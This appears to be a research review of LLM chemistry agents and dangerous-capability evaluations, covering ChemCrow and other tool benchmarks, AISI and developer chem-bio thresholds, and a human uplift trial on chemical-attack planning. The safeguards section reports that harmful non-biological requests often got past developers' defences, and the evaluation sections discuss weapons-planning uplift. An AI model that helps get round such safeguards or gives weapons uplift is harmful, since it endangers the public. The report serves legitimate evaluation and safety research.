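Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) worked with expert chemists to write 14 tasks, including planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reactions. They gave each task to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Four expert chemists then graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. According to the preprint of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the researchers tried to hide which system had written each answer by shuffling the order and having a model summarise ChemCrow's output, so that its record of tool calls would not identify it.

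The experts preferred ChemCrow, giving it 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy against 4.79 for plain GPT-4, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*. The two systems scored about the same for quality of reasoning, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. Plain GPT-4 did better only on easier tasks such as making paracetamol or the insect repellent DEET, where it could answer from memory and gave fuller instructions. The evaluation's fourteen tasks are too few to represent chemistry as a whole, and Bran and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may be biased.

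ChemCrow also planned syntheses of DEET and three known catalysts and ran them on RoboRXN, a robotic laboratory at IBM. All four syntheses gave the intended compound. The robot could not always run the first procedures, typically because they had too little solvent or an invalid purification step. The agent used the robot's error messages to revise these procedures until the software accepted them. The tool that started a synthesis asked the user for permission first.

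Four successes are weak evidence of reliability. A system that succeeds 47% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding four times in a row. The targets were also known compounds, and Bran and colleagues note that a person with the same tools could probably have obtained the same result without the agent.

Correct tool output did not guarantee a correct answer. To test reproducibility, Bran and colleagues ran one task five times. The task asked for the products of the same reaction with two different catalysts and an explanation of the difference. The tools gave the correct products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread the SMILES string for one product and drew the wrong conclusion about how the reactions differed.

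### Why a GPT-4 grader preferred the wrong answers

Bran and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and on average it gave plain GPT-4 higher marks than ChemCrow. One task was to plan a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst, one of the three catalysts the robot made. ChemCrow proposed a single reaction, with conditions and quantities, which the experts rated highly. Plain GPT-4 proposed a long route that repeatedly attached and removed temporary groups to protect parts of the molecule. Most of these steps were unnecessary, and the route did not lead to the catalyst. The GPT-4 grader still gave plain GPT-4 the higher mark, because its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

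The experts checked whether the reactions would give the product. The grader, GPT-4, lacked the knowledge to do this and rewarded answers that were fluent and looked complete. Its instructions may have added to the problem, since they limited it to considering whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct. Instructions to check every structure might have helped, but GPT-4 would still have been looking for mistakes it was prone to make itself.

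A model's grades are therefore weak evidence about chemistry unless someone has checked them against chemists' judgements or experimental results. A grader that overlooks errors makes the models it grades appear more capable than they are. It can also reverse a ranking, as happened here, so a study that only compares systems can be wrong too.

Newer graders can do much better than GPT-4 did in 2023. Xie and colleagues checked routes with software that looks for impossible structures, then had a language model look for faults in each step. A researcher with a background in synthetic chemistry reviewed 59 of the routes and agreed with the automatic verdict on 57. However, the 59 routes covered only six target compounds, and the researcher knew the automatic verdicts. The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer model and how much from the step-by-step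 checks.

People who cannot judge the chemistry in an answer are in much the same position as the GPT-4 grader. They can see that the answer is well organised and uses technical terms, but not that one of its reactions gives the wrong product. This is an inference, because nobody asked novices to grade ChemCrow's answers. The researchers gave the expert graders drawings of the named compounds, which a novice would not have. Some of GPT-4's answers took considerable work to interpret because the names did not match the reactions described. A novice might buy the named compound without noticing that the next instruction was for a different one.

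### When tools did not help

ChemCrow's results suggested that adding tools to a model would generally make it better at chemistry. Yu, Baker and colleagues tested this on a much larger set of questions in *Tooling or Not Tooling?* (2025). They built ChemToolAgent, first called ChemAgent, by improving some of ChemCrow's tools and adding 16 new ones, for a total of 29. They ran it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared it with the same models without tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 14 specialised tasks and for both sets of exam questions.

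| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a molecule from its SMILES | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predicting a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Finding starting materials | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
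| Graduate-level exam questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

Tools greatly improved most of the specialised results but lowered every exam score. The exam sets have only 70 and 93 questions, so each drop is about five to seven questions and could be partly due to chance. But scores fell for both models on both sets, and averaging over three runs reduced some of the noise. ChemCrow did even worse on the exams, answering 43.3% of the school and college questions correctly with GPT-4o.

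A chemistry expert helped Yu and colleagues classify the errors that ChemToolAgent made with GPT-4o. On the specialised tasks, 101 of 102 errors came from the tools. A tool gave a wrong result in 97 cases, and tools contradicted each other in four. The remaining error was an input in the wrong format. In these cases the model almost always chose a suitable tool and used it properly, then passed on the wrong result.

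On the school and college exam questions, by contrast, the model's own reasoning caused 59 of 64 errors, and tools caused the other five. Of the reasoning errors, 48 were wrong chemical knowledge or faulty logic. In the rest, the model chose the wrong final answer after a correct analysis, overlooked information, made an algebra mistake or left its reasoning incomplete. The general approach was right in every case, and the mistake occurred partway through.

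The preprint of *Tooling or Not Tooling?* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent asked what is left after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. The agent correctly calculated that this was 0.0117 mol of rubidium and 0.0063 mol of bromine. Two atoms of rubidium react with each molecule of bromine, so the rubidium needs only 0.0117 ÷ 2 = 0.00585 mol of bromine, and about 65 mg of bromine is left over. The agent calculated the 0.00585 mol and noted that it was less than the 0.0063 mol available, yet concluded that the bromine would run out first. In a real preparation, the same mistake would make every yield calculation wrong.

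Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower exam scores but tested neither. Having to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output at once may distract the model from the chemistry. Tool output that conflicts with its existing knowledge may also confuse it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may switch between these tasks more easily.

Liu and colleagues find that stronger models gain more from tools. They gave 14 models 75 chemistry tools and 1,078 tasks, ranging from designing molecules to interpreting measurements. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored only 0.545 out of 1, and planning syntheses and improving reaction conditions were the hardest areas. The agents often submitted chemically invalid results even though their tools had run without errors. For example, a program that calculates a molecule's energy can return a plausible number after the agent has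 given it the wrong arrangement of electrons. The study did not test any Claude model or OpenAI's flagship models, so the best agents available would probably score higher.

### Errors in newer agents and in the tools themselves

The study by Xie and colleagues provides the clearest comparison of newer models with and without chemistry tools. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote routes directly through Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, its first-choice route passed the audit for 32.1% of 190 targets. When it controlled the chemistry tools, 65.8% passed. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 70.0% with the same tools. Retro*, an older search program that uses no language model, reached 73.7%, and only GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.9%, clearly beat it on this set. Retro* did worse than all three models on a set of 30 approved drugs, so how it compares with them depends on the targets.

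Of the tools, the programs that suggest individual reactions mattered most. Without them, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 70.4% to 42.3% on the 189 targets in that comparison. Removing the tools that analyse molecular structures made no statistically significant difference, although the test could have missed a drop of a few points.

Xie and colleagues also classified the faults that remained in routes planned with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent returned up to ten routes for each target, 1,250 in all, and 497 of them (39.8%) failed the audit:

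| Main fault | Share of failed routes |
|---|---|
| Carbon atoms appear or disappear | 22.9% |
| The product has atoms joined in the wrong places or a ring of the wrong size | 34.8% |
| The reagent cannot bring about the change | 9.5% |
| No known mechanism leads to the product | 32.8% |

More than half of the failed routes therefore contained a wrong structure, even though the agent had tools for checking structures. The figures for the last two faults are probably too low, because the audit counts a route with several faults only under the first that applies. The audit does not cover errors in quantities or omitted laboratory steps.

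An agent may find a fault and still not fix it. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to criticise proposed reactions, but the model sometimes described a reaction as flawed and then included it in the final route. Further training on successful examples reduced chemically impossible steps across 40 routes from 27 to 7. Invented changes to the carbon skeleton fell only from 14 to 12, and Xie and colleagues suggest that eliminating them will probably require stricter software checks.

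A model may be unable to detect a tool's errors. *ChemHAS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce these errors by adding layers of checking. It puts a tool under the control of an agent, which can accept, correct or replace the tool's output. It then treats this agent as a tool for another agent, and keeps adding layers as long as each one improves the score on a set of practice questions. It also combines different tools in the same way.

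The extra layers helped, but only slightly on some tasks. Average accuracy in predicting molecular properties rose from 74% with a single agent to 81%. The share of molecules that the system drew exactly right from a written description rose from 34% to 38%. The share of reaction products it predicted correctly rose from 87% to 90%, while Chemformer, a specialised program that works without an agent, scored 91%. Each of these tasks had about 100 test questions, so a difference of one to three points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o on its own predicted only 1% of the products correctly, so nearly all of the system's accuracy on that task came from the tools.

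Agreement between tools can also help identify errors. In the routes that Xie and colleagues examined, fewer than 2% of the steps suggested by at least two prediction programs failed the audit, compared with 28.6% of those suggested by only one. An agent could therefore check steps suggested by only one program more carefully. But programs trained on the same records may make the same mistakes, and the audit's verdicts come partly from a language model.

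### Results from the laboratory

Only a few reports of agents tested in laboratories since 2025 include a failure rate. One concerns an organic synthesis agent developed by researchers at onepot.ai, the company behind SynthBench. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that the agent carried out seven established types of reaction for customers and research projects, with two to five standard procedures for each. On average, between 12% and 50% of attempts failed, depending on the reaction. The agent could change a procedure and try again.

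Some of the failures may not have been the model's mistake. A sensible procedure can fail because a particular molecule doesn't react as expected, so a good chemist would have failures too. The published range does not separate these failures from those caused by bad instructions. It also comes from people with a commercial interest in the system.

Xie and colleagues also tested two of their agent's routes in the laboratory, and chemists made both target compounds after revising the routes. For the first compound, the chemists expected two parts of the molecule to compete for the same reagent, so they protected one of them. They also moved a coupling reaction from late in the route to the beginning, because they expected the bulky later molecule to react poorly. The second route needed smaller changes, mainly to the starting materials and the laboratory details. The individual reactions were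 mostly well-known types, although the compounds were complex and built from existing cancer drugs.

The seven steps in the main sequence for the first compound had yields of 52% to 89%, or about 6% overall. This is enough to show that the revised route works, but a worse route might yield too little product. Nobody ran the original routes, so it is unknown whether they would have failed completely or only given less product. Xie and colleagues state that the two syntheses are not an estimate of how often the agent would succeed without help. The 97.9% audit result doesn't measure this either, because the audit mainly checks for impossible chemistry, while the chemists objected mostly to side reactions, low yields and the order of steps.

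Kumar and colleagues list two further systems. ChemAgents (2025) used several cooperating agents in an automated laboratory for six tasks, from synthesis to improving materials. A 2026 system translated published procedures into a language that robots can follow, then checked them in simulation before running them. Chemists had therefore already carried out its reactions. Kumar and colleagues list what each system did but give no failure rates. They also point out that some automated laboratories work without a language model, so a fair test would show whether adding one improves the results.

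*Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes an agent with a narrower job in materials science, checking 203 measurements of how much light passed through thin films. The standard software failed to produce a value for 20 of them. The agent obtained values for 16 by adjusting the settings within fixed limits and declined to give one for the other four. It changed none of the 183 values the software had already produced. The analysis was routine and involved no synthesis, and most of the failures were easy to notice because the software had returned nothing, whereas a wrong but plausible value would have been harder to catch.

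Laboratory results also can't confirm everything an agent writes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that an agent can run a correct procedure, obtain a real measurement and still give an unsupported explanation for it. Suppose a batch of aspirin melts at too low a temperature because it is wet, and the agent blames the acetic anhydride. The measurement is correct, but a student who believes the agent will replace the acetic anhydride instead of drying the aspirin for longer.

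## Assessments by AI developers and public bodies

AI developers and government institutes also test models, often before release and with questions they keep private. They usually treat chemical and biological weapons as one category of risk, but most of the tests they describe in any detail are biological, so a finding about the category may not come from a chemical test.

### The UK AI Security Institute

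The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

AISI has separate question sets for chemistry and biology, called Chemistry QA and Biology QA. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on general knowledge, laboratory techniques, experiment design and the output of scientific software. Experts with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience also answered the questions to provide a baseline. The table gives AISI's verbal descriptions of how the models scored relative to the experts in each subject.

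| Type of test | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | Experts scored 48%; models are "quickly catching up" | Experts scored 38%; the best models scored up to 60% higher |
| Written laboratory protocols | No results | Three procedures; models have written feasible protocols since late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions | Experts scored 38% | Experts scored 44%; the best models scored almost 90% higher |
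| Novices with a model compared with novices using the internet | No results | The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high |

"Catching up" could mean that models were still approaching the chemists' score, or that they had passed it by less than they had passed the biologists' score. AISI repeats the ambiguity in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, where it describes models as far above PhD level in both subjects in a heading but only in biology in the text below. The second reading is more likely, because AISI also says, in a list of milestones, that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions.

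A smaller lead over the experts in chemistry would not necessarily mean that the models are worse at it, because the experts scored higher in chemistry than in biology. The biology experts scored 38%, so a model 60% above them would score about 61% (1.6 × 38%). The same score in chemistry would be only 27% above the experts. A perfect score would be 163% above the experts in biology and 108% above them in chemistry.

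A model could outperform the experts by scoring just 49% on Chemistry QA and 39% on the chemistry troubleshooting questions, which would still mean getting most of the troubleshooting questions wrong. Because AISI deliberately made the questions difficult, these percentages do not show how often a model errs in ordinary laboratory work.

All three tasks in AISI's detailed results on protocols, which are step-by-step laboratory instructions, are biological procedures, although AISI mentions chemistry protocols as an example of its longer tasks and labels a summary chart "chemistry & biology". Language models graded each protocol from 1 to 10, with a score below 5 meaning that it lacked something essential. AISI then checked some of the protocols in a wet lab, which can catch grading mistakes like those GPT-4 made in the ChemCrow study. AISI reports no similar check of a chemical procedure.

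In the comparison between novices, which also comes from biology, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure, either with leading models or with the internet alone. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), where success means writing a feasible protocol, not carrying it out. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the uplift in percentage points depends on how well the internet group did. If 20% of that group succeeded, 54% would succeed with a model, an uplift of 34 points. If 5% succeeded, 20% would succeed with a model, an uplift of 15 points.

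AISI did test chemistry in its troubleshooting questions, which describe common problems in experiments and ask what to do about them. A harmless question might describe aspirin crystals that melt at too low a temperature and ask for the likely cause. Every leading model in AISI's recent tests beats the experts at troubleshooting, and the best models score almost 90% higher. But AISI gives that figure alongside an expert score of 44%, which is the biology baseline, so the best biology score was about 84%. AISI plots the chemistry results but doesn't state the models' lead in words. Language models graded these answers too, and AISI is still working on how to validate such graders.

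Good troubleshooting could make other errors less serious, since a user whose first attempt fails could ask the model why. These questions do not test whether that works in practice, because they supply a written description of the problem, which a real user would first have to notice and describe correctly.

AISI has also asked models about photographs from experiments. Models first outperformed experts in mid-2025 on three tasks, on which the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. AISI withholds the names of the tasks, but they build on its protocol tasks, and its examples include bacterial colonies and contamination. AISI lists glassware among the images that models can interpret, but gives no separate score for chemistry.

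In further internal studies, AISI found that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult wet-lab tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI does not state whether any of the tasks were chemical. The link between heavier use and success is weak evidence of uplift, because the novices chose how much to use the model. More persistent novices may have used it more and also been more likely to succeed.

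### Developers' thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and use them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a central question is whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Neither threshold has a separate version for chemical weapons.

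Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The model's results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, and it shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic explains that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human expertise. The card's executive summary gives one verdict for chemical and biological weapons together and names no individual tests. Anthropic may well have run chemical tests, but the summary doesn't show which, if any, contributed to the verdict.

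Anthropic has published more about the tests behind earlier decisions. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a trial of planning and acquiring biological weapons, virology tasks, questions about biological weapons, a test of evading DNA synthesis screening and several sets of general biology problems. The scenarios behind these tests also focused on biology. On this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave help that called for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and it released the model with them. The table of contents of its report on Claude Opus 4.1, published three months later, lists only biological results under "CBRN evaluations". In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a newer automated test for CB-2 with Claude Opus 4.8, which is also biological, since models must design RNA sequences.

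In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. A model below CB-2 may therefore still help capable people considerably. Anthropic considered the uplift from the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, again with some uncertainty.

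Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated CB-2 threshold, which covers novel biological and chemical weapons, among the changes since the previous report. Verdicts from different months may therefore use different definitions, so "not CB-2" in two system cards is weak evidence that capabilities stayed the same.

A developer can also carry a classification over from one model to the next. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic treated it as passing the same thresholds as earlier models. This is sensible for a model of similar ability, but the new classification may contain little new evidence. The capability Mowshowitz discusses is again biological. He finds Opus 5 marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology and asks why Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards,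 needs stricter biological filters than Opus 5. He reports Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and overcomplicates tasks. A test of chemical facts would miss these failures of judgement.

OpenAI has a comparable level, called High, for biology and chemistry together. It covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied the level in July 2025, as a precaution, to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software on its own. OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but this statement did not address chemical harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that OpenAI's report on the model o3, published a few months earlier, included a modified version of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about biological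 laboratory protocols.

The safeguards based on these classifications also seem to put biology first. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with what it calls expanded biological safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where Fable 5.1's extra safeguards block certain tasks. Those safeguards may also cover chemistry, though it is not among the examples. But AISI found that developers' defences had improved most against biological misuse, and that other kinds of harmful request often got past them much more easily. AISI also cautions that getting an answer from a model does not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

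### What developers leave out of their reports

Outsiders need details of a developer's tests to judge whether the results support its conclusion about chemistry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of the details to report. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere wrote it in consultation with 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It mainly covers benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on human uplift studies in an appendix.

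| Subject | What a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat and capability that the test concerns, the result that would establish or rule out that capability, and a sample question and response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading rules came about, and how well graders agreed with one another |
| Getting the model's best performance | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
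| Results | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions |
| Human comparison | Who took part, how they were recruited and how their test differed, or why there was no human group |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, any notable disagreements, and the time allowed for studying the results before release |

The paper reports that many developers omit basic information about how they ran a test, its results and how it affected their decisions. Some use private tests with little documentation, or change a public benchmark without clearly explaining how. Others claim that a model beats the average person without defining the comparison group, or provide no human comparison at all.

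Missing information about safeguards makes errors especially hard to study, because a model that refuses to answer a chemistry question may get the same zero as one that names the wrong reagent. A low score could then mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but refuses, or that the testers did not ask in the right way. Only a lack of knowledge would still protect against misuse if somebody got around the safeguards.

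Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details of their tests, because publishing them might help someone with harmful aims. STREAM suggests giving the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. It also acknowledges that developers write these reports under commercial time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

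A complete report under STREAM would make it much easier to tell whether a test was chemical, since the developer would have to name the threat and show a sample question. The checklist assesses reporting rather than the quality of the evaluation. A developer could document biological tests perfectly and still have no evidence about chemistry.

### The conclusions of the OPCW

The OPCW deals only with chemical weapons, so its conclusions are specific to chemistry. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board concludes that AI planning tools can now help people find synthesis routes, select reagents and improve reaction conditions. The group therefore expects these tools to lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and to shorten the search for a workable route.

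Planning has been only one of the obstacles to making highly toxic chemicals illegally. The group also lists the tacit knowledge needed to solve problems, improve a reaction and scale it up, as well as access to materials, equipment and suppliers. It does not claim that planning tools remove these other obstacles, but it thinks automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical experience in future. Such laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but they are becoming easier to buy and operate remotely.

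The group mainly drew on outside speakers and published research. On how planning tools help, it cites the paper on Chemformer, the reaction predictor from the *ChemHAS* comparison. That paper is about the program's predictions, not what people achieve with them. The group also cites a 2022 study in which researchers got a drug-discovery model to propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. The model was a different kind of AI from a chatbot, and the study dealt with choosing a target molecule on a computer, which comes before any synthesis.

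Even this group draws on research about biology. It cites a paper on AI and synthetic biology when suggesting that AI could give people with little technical training access to sophisticated chemistry. It also takes the idea of testing models for dangerous capabilities before release from an analysis of biological models, and proposes that suppliers of chemical planning tools might do something similar. Relying on biology is reasonable where the two fields share a problem, such as checking who is using a service, but it is less convincing as evidence about skill, because growing cells and running a chemical reaction require different practical experience.

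The group also counts accidents as misuse, including those that happen because people know too little or rely too heavily on a program's output. Its recommendations include exercises based on realistic uses and regular technical assessments of automated laboratories. If the exercises compared people with and without AI, they could provide evidence about uplift that a review of published research cannot.

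### What a precautionary classification shows

A developer that classifies a model as a precaution has decided that it cannot safely assume the model to be below the threshold. This requires much less evidence than showing that the model is above it. Suppose a developer thinks that missing a dangerous model would be 20 times as costly as adding unnecessary safeguards, and that *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold. It should add the safeguards if:

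20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/21, which is about 5%

With these invented figures, a developer could reasonably apply the classification to a model it believed was 90% likely to be below the threshold. The decision would show that the tests had not brought the probability of the model reaching the threshold below 5%, but it would not measure uplift. Two developers with the same evidence could decide differently because they weighed the consequences differently.

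Joint thresholds for "chemical or biological" weapons make it harder still to draw conclusions about chemistry. A model crosses such a threshold if it gives enough help with either, so strong results in virology could justify CB-1 or High even if the model were poor at chemistry. A finding that a model has not reached the threshold has to hold for both. Biological tests can therefore support only the biological part of Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities. The chemical part needs chemical tests, or a good argument that a model which falls short in biology would also fall short in chemistry.

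There is some basis for such an argument, because weaknesses in planning or in judging its own work could hold a model back in both subjects. But AISI's results suggest that models have not advanced at the same pace in the two subjects relative to experts. Chemical planning also depends on skills that virology questions do not test, such as writing the structure of a small molecule correctly.

The classifications also do not include an error rate, so a model could reach CB-1 while making frequent mistakes in chemistry. Few studies besides the one by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon have tested how much a model helps people with chemical tasks.

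## Human trials that included chemistry

Two studies from 2026 measured how much language models help people with chemistry potentially relevant to weapons, and their results seem to conflict. A trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights found no technical improvement in written plans for a chemical attack. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found that people with chemistry degrees answered about 48% of sensitive questions correctly with a model's help, up from about 32%. Neither study involved laboratory work. A smaller trial by Anthropic in 2024 also covered chemistry.

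### Who took part in the Amazon trial

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 took part across four subject areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Participants in the chemical part needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject. They could be studying for a chemistry degree but could not have finished one.

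The researchers excluded people with no scientific training because such people could not act on a model's instructions. They excluded people with more training partly because developers mostly want to know whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, and partly because experts can already make good plans, which might inflate the measured effect. The second reason is weak, because a comparison group of equally skilled people would remove this problem. The trial gives no information about trained chemists, although Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5 in June 2026 was about capable, well-resourced groups.

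The chemical part had three groups:

| Group | Participants | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising group | 45 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised the plan with the model |
| Internet-only group | 47 | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Model group | 45 | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

The researchers compared the 45 new plans from the model group with the 92 plans that the other two groups wrote on the first day. They also compared each revised plan from the revising group with its earlier version.

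Everyone in the chemical part worked from the same scenario and filled in a form that covered each stage of a plan. The model was unreleased, and participants knew it only by an alias. Across all four subjects, people held 6,829 conversations with it, about 19 for each plan written or revised with its help. The conversations averaged about four messages.

The researchers don't make clear whether they assigned people to groups at random. In an appendix they describe the study as a randomised trial, but when they explain how they formed the groups, they say only that they tried to balance them by previous experience with language models. They also don't make clear whether people with the model could also use a search engine. If they could not, equal scores would mean that the model was as useful as a search engine, and the trial would not show what a person gains from having both.

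### How the experts graded the plans

Twelve technical experts graded the science in the chemical plans. Each had a PhD in a relevant subject, was close to finishing one, or had specific expertise in chemical weapons. A separate group of 32 operational experts graded plans across all four subjects on non-scientific questions, such as whether the authorities would stop the plot.

Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. To hide this, the organisers removed mentions of the model and had everyone write in the same style. If two experts' scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points, another expert also graded the plan. Two experts could therefore differ by 29 percentage points on a measure without another expert grading the plan, although a gain of 10 points counted as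 material. Disagreements of that size would make real differences between the groups harder to detect.

For each stage, the technical experts scored accuracy and completeness and estimated the chance that the stage would succeed. The operational experts estimated the chance of success and the risk of discovery. All the experts also estimated the chance that the whole plan would lead to delivery of the weapon and the chance that it would cause mass casualties.

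The experts graded each stage as if the earlier ones had worked. In a plan for making aspirin, for example, they would grade the purification even if the reaction before it could not produce aspirin. Only the estimates for the whole plan fully accounted for early mistakes. The experts did not mark a plan down for using short bullet points if its writer could probably have supplied the details, but they did lower the score if it omitted a crucial step.

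The trial has no data on the kinds of error in the plans. Under the guidelines, the experts had to consider wrong or missing steps when choosing a score, but they did not have to record what those steps were or why they were wrong. A low accuracy score could therefore come from a wrong reagent, a wrong quantity or a route that could never work. The conversations with the model might contain this information. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used transcripts from a laboratory trial in biology to show that models frequently gave participants incorrect advice. Someone could analyse the chemical conversations in the Amazon trial in the same way, though the results would need careful handling before publication.

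### The rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues call an improvement material uplift if it meets two conditions:

- The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- The difference is at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%.

A measure must meet both conditions for new plans and again for revised plans. If one measure does this at any stage, the whole subject passes.

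The study compares many measures, so some differences would look significant by chance. To account for this, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts as significant only if a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 0.25% of the time.

The researchers fixed the rule in advance, so they could not choose a favourable definition after seeing the results. The rule is strict, which makes a false alarm unlikely but also means it misses more real improvements. "No material uplift" can therefore describe anything from no effect to a moderate one.

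### The chemical results

The chemical part did not meet the rule, and the researchers detected no technical uplift. Some operational measures improved in the revised plans and came close to the threshold, but the new plans showed no similar improvement. Gupta and colleagues consider technical uplift the more important kind for chemical and biological risk. They gave low-to-medium priority to finding out why the model had improved the operational side of existing chemical plans.

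The experts' average estimates for whole plans were low. The table covers only plans made with the model's help.

| Estimated chance | New plans | Revised plans | All assisted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, according to technical experts | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| Delivery, according to operational experts | 17% | 28% | 23% |
| Mass casualties, according to technical experts | 12% | 11% | 11% |
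| Mass casualties, according to operational experts | 16% | 23% | 19% |

The study also has a reliability criterion, which compares the lower of the two expert averages with thresholds based on a database of past plots. For chemistry, the thresholds are 55% for delivery and 3% for mass casualties. The assisted plans were well below the delivery threshold and above the mass-casualty threshold.

Passing the threshold for mass casualties is not evidence of uplift, because the criterion leaves out the plans that people wrote with a search engine, which may have scored just as well. The lack of technical uplift suggests that the technical experts' estimates for the two kinds of plan were not far apart.

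The technical experts also gave almost the same chance to mass casualties as to delivery, both about 11%. Taken literally, this means that nearly every successful delivery would cause mass casualties. The technical experts in the biological part gave averages of 7% for delivery and 2.6% for mass casualties. The chemical experts may have had good reasons for giving such similar estimates, or they may not have distinguished clearly between the two questions. Their estimate for mass casualties is therefore less reliable than their estimate for delivery.

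### Expert-level instruction and an 11% chance of success

The experts rated the model's instruction for 69% of the chemical plans as at least equal to that of a teacher with a PhD who is used to explaining technical subjects to beginners. The share was 19% in biology, 26% in the nuclear part and 68% in the radiological part. Different panels of technical experts rated chemistry and biology, so part of the gap between the two may come from how strict each panel was.

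These high ratings are compatible with an 11% chance of delivery, because failures add up over the stages of a plan as they do over the steps of a synthesis route. If each of five stages had a 65% chance of success, all five would succeed only 12% of the time. A participant can also leave part of a good explanation out of the plan, or combine two correct explanations that don't fit together.

This rating also had no comparison group, so it does not measure uplift. Chemistry had the highest share of expert-level ratings in the trial but no material uplift. This suggests that participants with a search engine found enough information to write plans of similar technical quality, or that participants with the model could not make full use of its explanations.

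Another criterion measured how often the model gave scientific or technical instructions, and 97.8% of the chemical plans met it. This figure is weak evidence of quality, because a program only checked whether a response contained both a word typical of instructions, such as "procedure", and a scientific word, such as "gram". A response with the wrong number of grams would still count.

### How large a gain could the trial have missed?

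A trial may find no significant difference because none exists or because it has too few participants. A trial's statistical power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Trials commonly aim for 80% power.

The comparison of new chemical plans has 45 plans on one side and 92 on the other. For a simple comparison of two averages, the smallest difference that it would detect 80% of the time is approximately:

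(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/45 + 1/92) = 0.51 standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from one plan to another. If it were 20 points on a percentage scale, an invented figure, the trial would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 10 points, which is the smallest difference that is material under the rule. Gupta and colleagues used a rank-based test, for which the result would be similar.

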